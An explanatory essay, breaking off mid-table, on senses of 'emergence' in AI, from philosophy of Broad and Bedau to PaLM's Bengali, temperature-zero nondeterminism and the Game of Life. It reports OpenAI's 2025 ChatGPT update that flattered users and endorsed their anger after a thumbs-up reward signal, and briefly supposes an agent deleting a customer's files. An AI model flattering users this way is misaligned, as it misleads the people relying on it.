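# What "emergence" means in AI systems: practical unpredictability and irreducible novelty

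## Parts, wholes and what it takes to predict a system

Emergence is when a system with many parts has properties or behaviour that none of the parts has on its own. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle. The Victorian philosopher George Henry Lewes first used the word for it in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, and the word has since spread through biology, physics and engineering to AI research, gaining new meanings. Two of these meanings matter to anyone responsible for the safety of an AI system. Some people call a behaviour emergent when nobody foresaw it from what they knew about the parts, while others mean that nobody could have foreseen it, however much they knew.

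It is easy to confuse a skill that nobody set out to produce with one that nobody could have predicted. In April 2023, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, the correspondent Scott Pelley described a Google language model, PaLM, that answered questions in Bengali, a language he said it was not trained to know. He called "emergent properties" the most mysterious of the AI issues under discussion, which suggests that nobody could have predicted the skill. When BuzzFeed News asked Google about the segment, the company's spokesman Jason Post also called the Bengali skills emergent, but he made the far more modest claim that PaLM had practised completing sentences in many languages, including Bengali, and that nobody had trained it to translate or answer questions. His statement supports only the conclusion that nobody had set out to produce the skill.

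Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. Anyone who had read that paper had some reason to expect the model to know some Bengali, although it would be hard to tell from so small a share how well it would translate. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, making the general point that if you create ignorance about the training data, of course the system's performance will surprise people. Some of the mystery therefore came from what viewers did not know about PaLM.

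### Components, states and resultant properties

A component is any part of a system that one can describe on its own. Its specification is what people know and have written down about it alone: its code, parameters, documentation, instructions or test record. An interaction is any influence of one component on another. It may not appear in any specification, because each specification covers only one component.

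A system's microstate is the detailed state of all its parts, and a macrostate is a state of the whole that summarises the microstate. For two distinguishable dice, the microstate is the pair of faces (36 possibilities) and the macrostate is their total (11 possibilities). The pair determines the total, but most totals can come from more than one pair. Six different pairs add up to seven, for example. Philosophers call this one-way dependence supervenience, meaning that the whole cannot differ unless something in the parts differs. The computer scientist Rushby applies it to the mind in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*. A new idea requires some change in the state of the neurons, though more than one neural state may go with the same idea. Most theorists of emergence accept this kind of dependence, so it does not distinguish emergent properties from ordinary ones.

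A resultant property follows straightforwardly from the parts. The standard example is total weight, since the weight of a pile of stones is the sum of the weights of the stones. The total doesn't change if one swaps two stones of the same weight, regroups them, or takes the pile apart and rebuilds it. The philosopher William Wimsatt called properties that pass such tests "aggregative" and counted those that fail as emergent. The shape of a flock fails because it depends on how each bird responds to its neighbours. Rearranging the same birds at random would destroy the shape without changing their combined weight.

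The temperature of a gas is harder to classify. No single molecule has a temperature, but the temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules (in symbols, ³⁄₂kT equals the average of ½mv², where k is a constant, m a molecule's mass and v its speed). Someone who knew every molecule's speed could therefore calculate it, so a property that the parts lack can still be calculated from them. Rushby concludes that a quality is emergent only until somebody learns to explain it, after which it becomes resultant. Defenders of strong emergence, the claim that some properties of wholes cannot be deduced from the parts even in principle, would deny that this happens in every case.

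### What an AI system consists of

A present-day chatbot is built around a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter so that the right word becomes slightly more likely, and the process repeats across an enormous body of text. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University stresses in its explainer on emergent abilities that programmers write the learning procedure, not the resulting skills.

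A network's developer has every parameter on file, but this record is almost useless for predicting what the network will do. Few people could learn anything about its behavior by reading a list of a billion numbers. A car maker's record of a gearbox is less complete, yet a mechanic can study the gearbox and say what will happen if a tooth breaks.

The training data and the training objective also belong on the list of parts, even though they are used before release. Developers usually add further training stages after the first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. It trains the model on examples of good responses, then has the model write its own, scores them with reward signals for correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to favour what scored well. These signals interact. In April 2025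 the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

The system gains more parts when it runs. The model receives standing instructions, called the system prompt, along with whatever the user types. It may also have a memory of earlier conversations and tools for searching the web or running code. A model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps is called an agent.

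A system's users are also parts of it, and leaving them out can make its behavior look emergent when it isn't. Early in 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity, and commentators took this for machine intelligence arising by itself. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The agents' software makes them post at regular intervals when left alone, and a human prompt disrupts that pattern. Li concluded from this evidence that the viral stories were overwhelmingly the work of people.

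The last item on the list is other agents. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* gives the harmless example that hospitals could use several agents to retrieve records and coordinate admissions. Ordinary users tend to find it uncanny when agents organise themselves into teams. It might seem less so given an explanation from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, reported in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. Brown says OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to pursue goals together.

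### Predicting, deriving and explaining

To predict a system's behaviour is to say in advance, correctly and not by luck, what it will do. A chemist can use Boyle's law to predict that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature will double its pressure, even without knowing that gases are made of molecules.

Deriving a behaviour means working it out from the parts and the rules they follow. Physicists derive Boyle's law by calculating how often and how hard gas molecules strike the walls of their container. The derivation came long after the law, and engineers still use the law because it is quicker than repeating the derivation.

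People can often explain a behaviour only after it has happened. In November 2025 OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of its model GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward signal for this personality gave higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the company inferred the spread from mention rates that rose together. The explanation is still fairly good, but it came months after the habit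 appeared and so was not a prediction.

People can sometimes predict a system's behavior without deriving it from the system's parts, or derive it too slowly to predict it. Chemists before quantum mechanics could predict many reactions that they could not derive from the physics of atoms. AI developers can similarly use scaling laws to forecast quite accurately how much better a larger model will get at guessing the next word, without deriving the improvement from the model's parameters. And someone who could derive tomorrow's storm from the motion of the air, but only by a calculation that takes a week, could not use that calculation to forecast the storm.

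For safety, predicting a failure before it happens matters more than explaining it afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes prediction as its own research field, considers whether anyone could have anticipated a delivery robot's failure to deliver a parcel.

### Unpredictable by whom, from what, at what cost, how exactly?

The same paper gives an invented example of six self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. System A does worse as the road gets more winding, and a simple formula using only that variable predicts its results well. System B is just as easy to predict from fog. Systems C and D require both variables, and for E and F a simple formula predicts little even with both. The average doesn't help a passenger decide whether to set out tonight, but a map would help a passenger using System A because it shows how winding the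 road is.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a definition. Let v be the outcome of interest, such as a safe arrival, and p̂ a predictor that assigns probabilities to outcomes. Let S be a penalty that grows as the prediction misses. The unpredictability Q of a system is then

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)],

where E is the average over the situations the system meets, and the minimum runs over every predictor that somebody could build within a budget b of data, computing power and time. In words, Q is the error that remains after the best affordable attempt. Change the budget or the information and Q changes, though the system stays exactly as it was. It follows that "this system is unpredictable" is an unfinished sentence. Four things have to go into it before anyone can check it.

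How predictable a system is depends partly on who is predicting. Developers, outside experts and users differ in their knowledge of a model and their experience with it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) studies the degree to which users *feel* able to predict a system. One participant expected the system to become more predictable with experience. That feeling may be mistaken. Assessments can differ even within one company. Before OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update, the formal tests looked good, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

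Anyone who claims that a system's behavior is unpredictable must also state what information the prediction would be based on. In the Bengali case, predictability depended on whether one had seen the list of training data. Forecasters' accuracy also changes with the information they have. CSET reports that researchers who made predictions in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, and that predictions made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate.

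Whether a habit can be predicted also depends on the effort put into looking for it. Christoph Riedl, a researcher who spoke to Northeastern Global News (2026) about the goblins, said that companies commit a whole data centre to training for months, have little influence once it starts, and learn of an unwanted habit only months later. The record partly supports him, since GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause. But OpenAI found the faulty reward signal by comparing outputs that the model had produced during training, so the evidence existed before anyone thought to make the comparison. A team that checks its reward signals for odd preferences may therefore be able to predict a habit that would surprise a team with no reason to look for it.

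The last consideration is accuracy, which depends on what one is trying to predict. Someone who commissions a marketing speech from a language model wants the wording to be a surprise but wants to be sure that it contains nothing offensive. Being unable to predict the exact words is therefore no defect, though being unable to predict whether they will be offensive might be. Chance also limits accuracy. If a coin has a 0.7 probability of landing heads, the best possible forecast is 0.7 every time. Its average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5, and no further effort can reduce it. Someone who measured an actual toss might do better, but only by using more information. For a system with no randomness, the error falls to zero once every computable predictor is allowed, though finding the right one may be hopeless in practice.

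Pelley and Post would have had less room to talk past each other had either filled in these blanks. "Nobody foresaw it" concerns particular people with a particular budget. "Nobody could have" covers every predictor, with complete information and unlimited effort, and needs correspondingly more evidence. Other uses of "emergent" are not chiefly about prediction at all. Five senses are in common use:

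| Sense | A behaviour or property is emergent when… |
|---|---|
| Irreducible novelty (strong emergence) | nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement |
| Derivable only by running the system (weak emergence) | it follows from the parts and their rules, but only a step-by-step simulation will reveal it |
| Not reliably predictable in practice (the narrow sense) | nobody could reliably predict it from the component specifications under real conditions |
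| A new level of description | a few summary variables predict what the system does without the detail of the parts |
| A sudden gain with scale (emergent ability) | smaller models lack it and larger ones have it |

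## Irreducible novelty: the strong claim and whether software could satisfy it

An animal's body contains the same chemical elements as rocks, air and water, but it behaves very differently. Vitalists explained the difference by a life force that only living things have. Mechanists replied that an animal is a very complicated machine and needs no extra ingredient. Strong emergence began in nineteenth-century Britain as a third answer, which held that ordinary matter follows extra laws once it forms certain wholes.

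### Laws that do not add up

John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the strong claim in *A System of Logic* (1843). When two people push a cart from behind, their joint effect is roughly the sum of what each would achieve alone. Mill called laws under which effects add up this way "homopathic". He thought the parts of living things combine differently, so adding up their separate effects gives the wrong answer. He called the laws for such cases "heteropathic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that these laws add to the basic laws of physics without replacing them.

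Samuel Alexander wrote in 1920 that life is a "new quality" with "special laws of behavior". He said investigators must accept it with "natural piety" because it "admits no explanation". He also described his view as "a species of the identity doctrine", so he may have thought life was less separate from its physical basis than these phrases suggest.

Broad (1925) gave the most exact statement of the strong claim in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. Suppose a whole consists of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. Broad calls its characteristic properties emergent if they "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with some other arrangement.

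The words about other wholes make the definition much harder to satisfy. Without them, almost everything would be emergent, as Broad shows with two taps filling a tank. Someone who has measured the flow from each tap alone can't deduce that the joint flow will be the sum of the two, because taps that share a pipe may each run more slowly when both are open. Predicting the joint flow also requires a law of composition, a rule for how separate effects combine, which people learn by observing other combinations. The rules of mechanics, which Broad calls a "suppressed premise", are so familiar that people forget they are using them.

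Broad thought that chemistry had no such general rule. In his view, silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, since the same combination always has the same properties. But he held that a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still have to examine a sample of silver chloride to learn what its properties are. By contrast, someone who had never seen a clock could predict exactly what it would do if they knew how springs and wheels behave in general and how the clock's parts fit together.

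Broad uses "in theory" to set aside ordinary human limits. He illustrates this with a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. The archangel could deduce the properties of silver chloride without a sample if chemistry works like clockwork, but would need a sample, as we do, if those properties are emergent.

### New powers and downward causation

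Like Broad, David Chalmers emphasizes deduction. In *Varieties of Emergence*, he calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) sets out the four conditions in Timothy O'Connor's 1994 definition of an emergent property. The property depends on the properties of the object's parts, in the sense of supervenience, but none of the parts has it. It is not a structural property, which consists simply in the parts' having certain properties and relations, as a wall's height does. It also directly influences how the parts behave.

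Philosophers call such an influence downward causation. A rolling wheel illustrates a harmless version. It carries each of its atoms along a looping path, so it's natural to say that the wheel's motion explains the atom's. But each atom moves only because of forces on it, mostly from its neighbours, and someone could calculate its path from those forces without considering the wheel. O'Connor makes the stronger claim that the whole affects its parts in a way that no calculation from the forces between them would capture. Chalmers draws a similar line between weak and strong downward causation. In a passage that appears in Closer to Truth's *Ellis's Strong Emergence and Top-Down Causation*, he says he does not know whether the strong kind exists, and he suggests quantum mechanics as the most likely place to find it.

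Strong downward causation conflicts with physicalism, the view that physical facts at the most basic level settle everything else. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, uses this conflict to sort the many accounts of emergence into Weak emergence, which is compatible with physicalism, and Strong emergence, which is not. In both, the whole depends on its parts but is partly independent of them in what it is and does. Wilson finds most existing arguments for Strong emergence unconvincing, including those about complex systems and consciousness, though she thinks some of these cases remain open to evidence. She makes an exception for free will, offering a new argument that it involves Strong emergence.

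A definition based on deduction and one based on powers could apply to different cases, but they lead to the same test for behaviour. If a whole has a new power over its parts, the parts will sometimes behave in ways that don't follow from their own rules, so anyone who calculated the system's behaviour from those rules would get it wrong.

### Why support fell away

British emergentism lost most of its following soon after Broad wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, attributes this to scientific progress, above all in quantum chemistry, which explains how atoms bond by applying physics to their electrons and nuclei. This removed Broad's best example. He had said only that no general law of chemical composition existed "so far as we know", and had granted that if one law governed all the particles in atoms, chemistry would be deducible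 in theory.

McLaughlin thought strong emergence was coherent. The basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs, and they don't rule out a force that appears only in certain complex arrangements. But he wrote in 1992 that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such a force. Defenders answer that physicists have added fundamental forces before, when the known ones could not account for what they saw. That is a fair reply to the objection that new forces are unscientific, but it isn't evidence that a force of this kind exists.

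Critics also raise the collapse objection. Even if a cell has some novel power, one could say that its molecules always had a hidden disposition to produce that power when arranged as a cell. The novelty then belongs to the parts rather than the whole. Broad anticipated this, and thought it made little practical difference whether one spoke of "latent" properties in silver and chlorine or of a special law for silver chloride, because either way one has to make the compound to discover its properties.

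Bedau says that strong emergence is logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", since by definition the new power can't come from combining the powers of the parts. This expresses discomfort but proves little. His better argument is that science seems to have little use for strong emergence. O'Connor had cited Michael Polanyi's work on embryonic cells and Roger Sperry's on consciousness as signs that science needed it. Bedau noticed that recent philosophical defences all cited the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most of which were about 25 years old, and concluded that no thriving research programme supported these defences. He proposed weak emergence instead, in which one can derive a system's behaviour only by simulating it, as the kind scientists need.

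### An argument about software

Physicists may yet find a force that appears only in complex wholes. For AI systems that run on digital computers, a short argument seems to settle the matter without waiting for them:

1. The code, the parameters, the inputs, any random seeds and the state of the hardware together fix every output.
2. Anyone who had all of these could derive the output by carrying out the computation.
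3. Nobody could derive a strongly emergent output, even in principle.

If all three statements are true, then no output of such a system is strongly emergent.

The first may look false to anyone who has asked a chatbot the same question twice and got two answers. Much of this variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. The software usually calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a random seed, so the same seed gives the same picks. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should never vary.

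In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sampling 1,000 answers at that setting from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

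The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a chip with many processing units, they got exactly the same result every time. This counts against a popular explanation, that the units finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time.

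The researchers traced the variation to how many other requests the server was handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, this can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

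The detailed counts come from one prompt and one model, but they are what we would expect from the argument's first statement. The variation came from an input the user couldn't see. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, the server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but unpredictable to any single user.

Making answers repeatable slows the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard software did in 26, about 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version, which also lets users get repeatable answers at temperatures above zero by setting a seed for each request. A company that wants to reconstruct a harmful answer has a practical reason to accept the slowdown, because otherwise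 the user's prompt and the seed may not be enough to reproduce it.

Some computers draw random numbers from a physical process instead of a seed, and if that process is truly random, nobody could predict the draws even in principle. This unpredictability is still not strong emergence. A single radioactive atom is unpredictable in the same way, and that has nothing to do with a whole having powers that its parts lack. Bedau treats each chance event as an external condition, so the draws count as inputs, and the output follows once they are given.

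The same argument applies to an agent that searches the web, reads email or talks to people. Its inputs arrive while it runs, and many are responses to what it has just done, so nobody has the full list in advance to make a forecast from. With a complete log, though, one could derive each action afterwards from the inputs the agent had received up to then. The argument does not extend to a system that includes its users. If Wilson is right about free will, such a system may well do strongly emergent things, but because of the people in it.

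### From fixed to derivable

The step from "fixed" to "derivable" needs an argument. Broad thought that silver and chlorine fix the properties of silver chloride, but that nobody could deduce those properties. A defender of strong emergence could likewise agree that code and inputs fix a program's output but deny that anyone could work it out from them.

We can answer this by applying Broad's definition to the parts of a computer. Digital chips consist largely of logic gates, tiny circuits that take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. A single NAND gate cannot add, but five wired together as follows can add two one-digit binary numbers, *a* and *b*.

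| Gate | What it receives | Its output when *a* and *b* are both 1 |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | *a* and *b* | 0 |
| G2 | *a* and the output of G1 | 1 |
| G3 | *b* and the output of G1 | 1 |
| G4 (units digit) | the outputs of G2 and G3 | 0 |
| G5 (carry digit) | the output of G1, twice | 1 |

Reading the carry digit first gives 10, which is two in binary. Someone who had never seen an adding circuit could fill in the last column from the wiring and the rule for one gate. The law of composition is that each gate treats the signal it receives as its input, and this holds in every circuit. A gate also can't have latent properties like silver's, because its two inputs allow only four combinations and the rule covers all four. By Broad's standard, then, the adder is not emergent, and neither is the clock.

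A language model is vastly larger, but its chips multiply and add using the same kind of gates. The size of the calculation doesn't affect a claim about what is possible in principle. Broad called overwhelming mathematical difficulty "a trivial qualification" and introduced the archangel to set it aside.

Carrying out the computation is a legitimate way to predict a model's output, though someone might object that it amounts to running the system and watching what happens, much as a chemist makes silver chloride and looks at it. The archangel could work through the model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, using only rules learned from other circuits, and write down the answer before anyone had switched the model on. If Broad had been right about chemistry, no calculation of this kind could have revealed the properties of silver chloride, and the chemist would have had to examine a sample.

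A defender of the strong claim could still say that gates follow different rules inside a large enough network. If so, some gate would output a 1 where its usual rule gives 0, and engineers could look for the discrepancy by repeating the arithmetic on other equipment. The 1,000 identical answers about Feynman do not rule this out, because a power that always acted in the same way would also produce identical answers. But engineers would need some reason to believe that gates behave differently in a chatbot than in a spreadsheet, and McLaughlin's complaint about missing evidence applies here at least as strongly as it did to chemistry.

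### In what sense neural networks are irreducible

Some philosophers describe the abilities of neural networks as irreducible. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that they are emergent in the same way as complex phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. He starts from the simplicity of the artificial neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a signal that depends on the total. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of such units could carry out any logical function. A single unit is easy to understand, but a large network can recognise cats in pictures that were not in its training data. This ability is spread across the weights of the whole network and does not belong to any one neuron or layer.

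The network's output is also not a sum of separate contributions. Neurons respond nonlinearly, so doubling the input need not double the output. Havlík explains that this nonlinearity is essential, because a stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer and could not handle complicated tasks. Networks can also be extremely sensitive to the weights they start training with. Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one of these weights by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the result as much as choosing all of them afresh.

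From this he concludes that there is "no analytical way" to infer what the whole model will do from knowledge of each neuron, or to work back from the model's abilities to the neurons. He tentatively calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". Similarly, he argues that one can't say in advance which patterns a model will pick up from its training data, or tell from an ability exactly which data produced it.

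These are good reasons to think that neural networks are hard to predict and that studying neurons one at a time won't explain much, but they don't show that an archangel would fail to predict the networks' behavior. If nonadditivity were enough for strong emergence, neural networks would qualify, and so would the five-gate adder, because a NAND gate's output isn't the sum of the separate effects of its two inputs. Sensitivity to tiny changes means that a predictor must know the starting weights exactly, but the same weights, data and random seeds still produce the same trained model when the arithmetic is the same.

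Havlík accepts most of what the argument about software needs. He says that a trained network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic and gives the same output for the same input. He also mentions random variations in rounding, which the Feynman experiment traced to batch size in the case of running a trained model. He explains irreducibility using Bedau's weak emergence, but prefers the term "realisation" to "simulation" because, he says, one can discover a network's abilities only by making them occur. But making them occur step by step from known rules is a way of deriving them.

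Havlík also makes the stronger claim that even in principle there is no satisfactory way to deduce a model's grasp of a general pattern from a detailed description of each neuron's activity. He may mean that the description would never mention cats, which is true and a good reason to want a higher-level description as well. But Broad's archangel could still calculate the network's answer to each of 10,000 labelled pictures and count the cats it had recognised. Havlík's evidence therefore supports irreducibility in the sense that there is no known way to get from the neurons to the behaviour without the full calculation, but not in Broad's sense, in which even the full calculation would fail.

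### Behaviour and experience

Broad thought that even if chemistry were purely mechanical, the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like. From the structure of atoms, the archangel could deduce that ammonia contains three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom and that it dissolves readily in water. The archangel could even predict the changes in a person's nose and nerves on breathing it in. But without having smelled ammonia or been told about the smell, the archangel could not know that those changes come with any smell at all, let alone that particular one.

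Chalmers makes the same separation and reserves strong emergence for conscious experience. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, he counts telling stimuli apart, reporting information and controlling behaviour among the "easy problems" of consciousness. Scientists have not solved them all, but he sees no deep difficulty in principle with a physical system doing these things. Everything an AI system writes or does is behaviour of this sort. The argument about software covers that behaviour and leaves open whether any experience accompanies it.

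The argument does restrict what one can consistently say about such experience. If a chatbot had feelings with a strong downward influence on its words, its output would depart from what the computation gives, contrary to the argument's second statement. So anyone who accepts the argument and believes that a chatbot has feelings must suppose either that the feelings work through the computation, adding no new power, or that they make no difference to what it writes. Some philosophers take the second view of human experience, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's experiences would then seem to play no part in explaining why they believe they have them. In either case, one could derive the sentence "I am conscious" from a chatbot's parameters and inputs, token by token, and still not know whether it was true.

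## Behaviour that can be derived only by running the system

Running a digital system always gives its output, but sometimes there is a quicker way to get it. Suppose a program starts at 3 and adds 7 at every step. The formula 3 + 7t gives its value after t steps, so we can calculate that it will reach 7,000,003 after a million steps without running it. Many programs seem to have no such formula, and finding out what they do at step one million requires working through the 999,999 steps before it. Bedau based his definition of weak emergence on this difference.

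### Bedau's definition

Bedau defines weak emergence for a system S made up of many small parts. A rule D, which he calls the microdynamic, determines how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. A macrostate P of S consists entirely of facts about the parts and their arrangement. P is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from D and the external conditions of S, but only by simulation.

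External conditions are outside influences on the system's parts. If S is deterministic and nothing enters it, the only external condition is its starting state. If S is open, whatever flows into it also counts.

Simulating S means applying D repeatedly. Applying D to the starting state C₀ gives C₁, applying D to C₁ gives C₂, and so on until the moment of interest, when one checks whether P holds. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with the formula 3 + 7t, forecasting step one billion takes barely longer than forecasting step ten.

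### Five cells and 1,103 steps

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all the cells change together according to one rule:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

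Some patterns are easy to forecast. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, because each cell has three living neighbours and survives, while no dead cell beside the block touches more than two living cells, too few for a new one to appear. A "glider" is a five-cell pattern that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after four million steps on an empty grid it will be a million cells away.

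The R pentomino also has five cells: three in a column, one to the left of the middle cell, and one to the right of the top cell. The first step is easy to do by hand. The middle cell has four living neighbours and dies, the other four survive, and two new cells appear to the left of the top and bottom of the column, which makes six. After that the pattern spreads irregularly. At step 100 it includes five blocks, and at step 150 only three.

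Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life grow forever, such as "glider guns", which keep producing gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino does is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and the stable pattern fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Simulation alone could never show that the growth has stopped for good, so the full derivation is 1,103 steps of simulation followed by a short argument. After those steps, the pattern has broken up into simple pieces that no longer affect one another, and anyone can work out what each piece will do from then on, as with the block.

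Bedau stresses that weakly emergent behaviour is predictable in principle. Anyone who has the rule and all the external conditions can simulate the system and know with certainty what it will do. Broad, by contrast, called a property emergent only if complete knowledge of the parts would not reveal it. A calculator vastly faster than ours would reach step 1,103 sooner, but Bedau thinks it would still have to go through the steps.

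He grants that some people would not call this prediction, since one just watches the behaviour unfold. In the Game of Life, simulating a pattern is the same as running it. But a developer who runs a copy of an agent in a closed test environment may learn that it would delete a customer's files before the real agent has access to any. That is a prediction in the ordinary sense, provided that the copy has the same external conditions as the real system. Nobody can guarantee this for an agent whose inputs arrive as it runs.

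### A fact about the system or about us

If Rushby is right that a quality stops being emergent once somebody explains it, "derivable only by simulation" describes our present ignorance, and a mathematician could make it false by finding a shorter derivation. Bedau disagrees. He thinks emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, even if nobody has looked for one, so people can be mistaken about whether a behaviour is emergent.

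Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, though he thinks the claim has ample empirical support. Rushby's view is therefore a useful warning that we may call a particular case weakly emergent and later have to take it back, but it doesn't show that the definition itself is about ignorance.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence*, by Berenstain, discusses a different objection, from Wilson. A macrostate derivable only by simulation may still be nothing over and above the states of the parts, so Wilson denies that Bedau has described any real independence of the whole. That seems right if independence means that the whole has powers of its own. But Bedau set out to avoid such powers, and the length of the shortest derivation can be a fact about the system even if the whole has none.

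Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, tries to show that mathematicians can objectively distinguish systems that must be simulated from those that can be forecast more quickly. He uses a 1992 result by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a collection of simple machines, each in one of several states. At every step, a global rule turns the number of machines in each state into a signal, 0 or 1, which determines how all the machines change. Some global rules treat all the states alike, for instance by giving 0 when every state has the same number of machines and 1 otherwise. Systems with such rules can be forecast in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. When the rule singles out particular states, forecasting is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial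 amount of memory. Huneman concludes that these systems are incompressible, so that nobody can do much better than simulate them.

This is better evidence than a history of failed attempts, but it isn't conclusive. Most computer scientists expect that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solutions, but nobody has proved it. The result also concerns a family of systems as a whole, and some members may be easy to forecast.

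Bedau's definition is also broad. Even a patternless scatter of living cells counts as weakly emergent if one can derive it only by simulation. Berenstain would exclude such cases by requiring that the macrostate be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. A chessboard passes this test because "alternate black and white" describes the whole board. The restriction makes sense for a scientist who wants to explain why order appears, but it would not help a safety engineer, who also has to deal with failures that have no pattern.

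It may be more useful to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation needs. The block needs hardly any, the glider needs four steps, and the R pentomino needs 1,103 steps. This avoids having to decide exactly where simulation ends and ordinary mathematical reasoning begins, and it suits the practical question of how much testing would be enough.

### Shortcuts that people learn by watching

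Thorén and Gerlee (2010), in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, worry that the definition excludes the systems it was meant to cover. Interesting complex systems usually have large-scale regularities, which can be used to predict their behaviour without running them. If the definition rules out systems with such shortcuts, it may apply only to chaotic systems with no large-scale order.

One of Bedau's own examples suggests a reply. In Norman Packard's computer model of evolution, simulated creatures search for food using strategies encoded in their genes. In one version, the mutation rate is also heritable. Bedau and a colleague found that mutation rates tended to fall to between 0.001 and 0.01, which was high enough to produce new strategies but too low to destroy good ones. They reasoned that the rate should rise if the creatures suddenly needed new strategies. At step 333,333 of one run,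 they scrambled every creature's strategy genes. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell as the population recovered.

Nobody had derived this pattern from the model's rules without simulation, so it could still be weakly emergent, even though researchers who had watched earlier runs could predict it. The definition excludes shorter derivations from the parts and their rules, but it allows forecasts based on experience of the whole system.

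### A claim of strong emergence in the Game of Life

Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, argues that even the Game of Life may contain strong emergence. He ran it 3,030 times on a grid of 201 by 201 cells with opposite edges joined, varying the share of cells alive at the start from 0% to 100%. Most runs that started with 7% to 70% of cells alive had about 2.9% alive after 5,000 steps.

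Schmickl then tried to get this figure from the rule without running anything. Three living neighbours can bring a dead cell to life, whereas four or more kill a living one, so he expected a balance at about 3.5 living neighbours out of eight, or 43.75%. That is 15 times too high. The same kind of estimate worked far better for three variants of the game:

| Rule | Estimate from the rule | Density after 5,000 steps |
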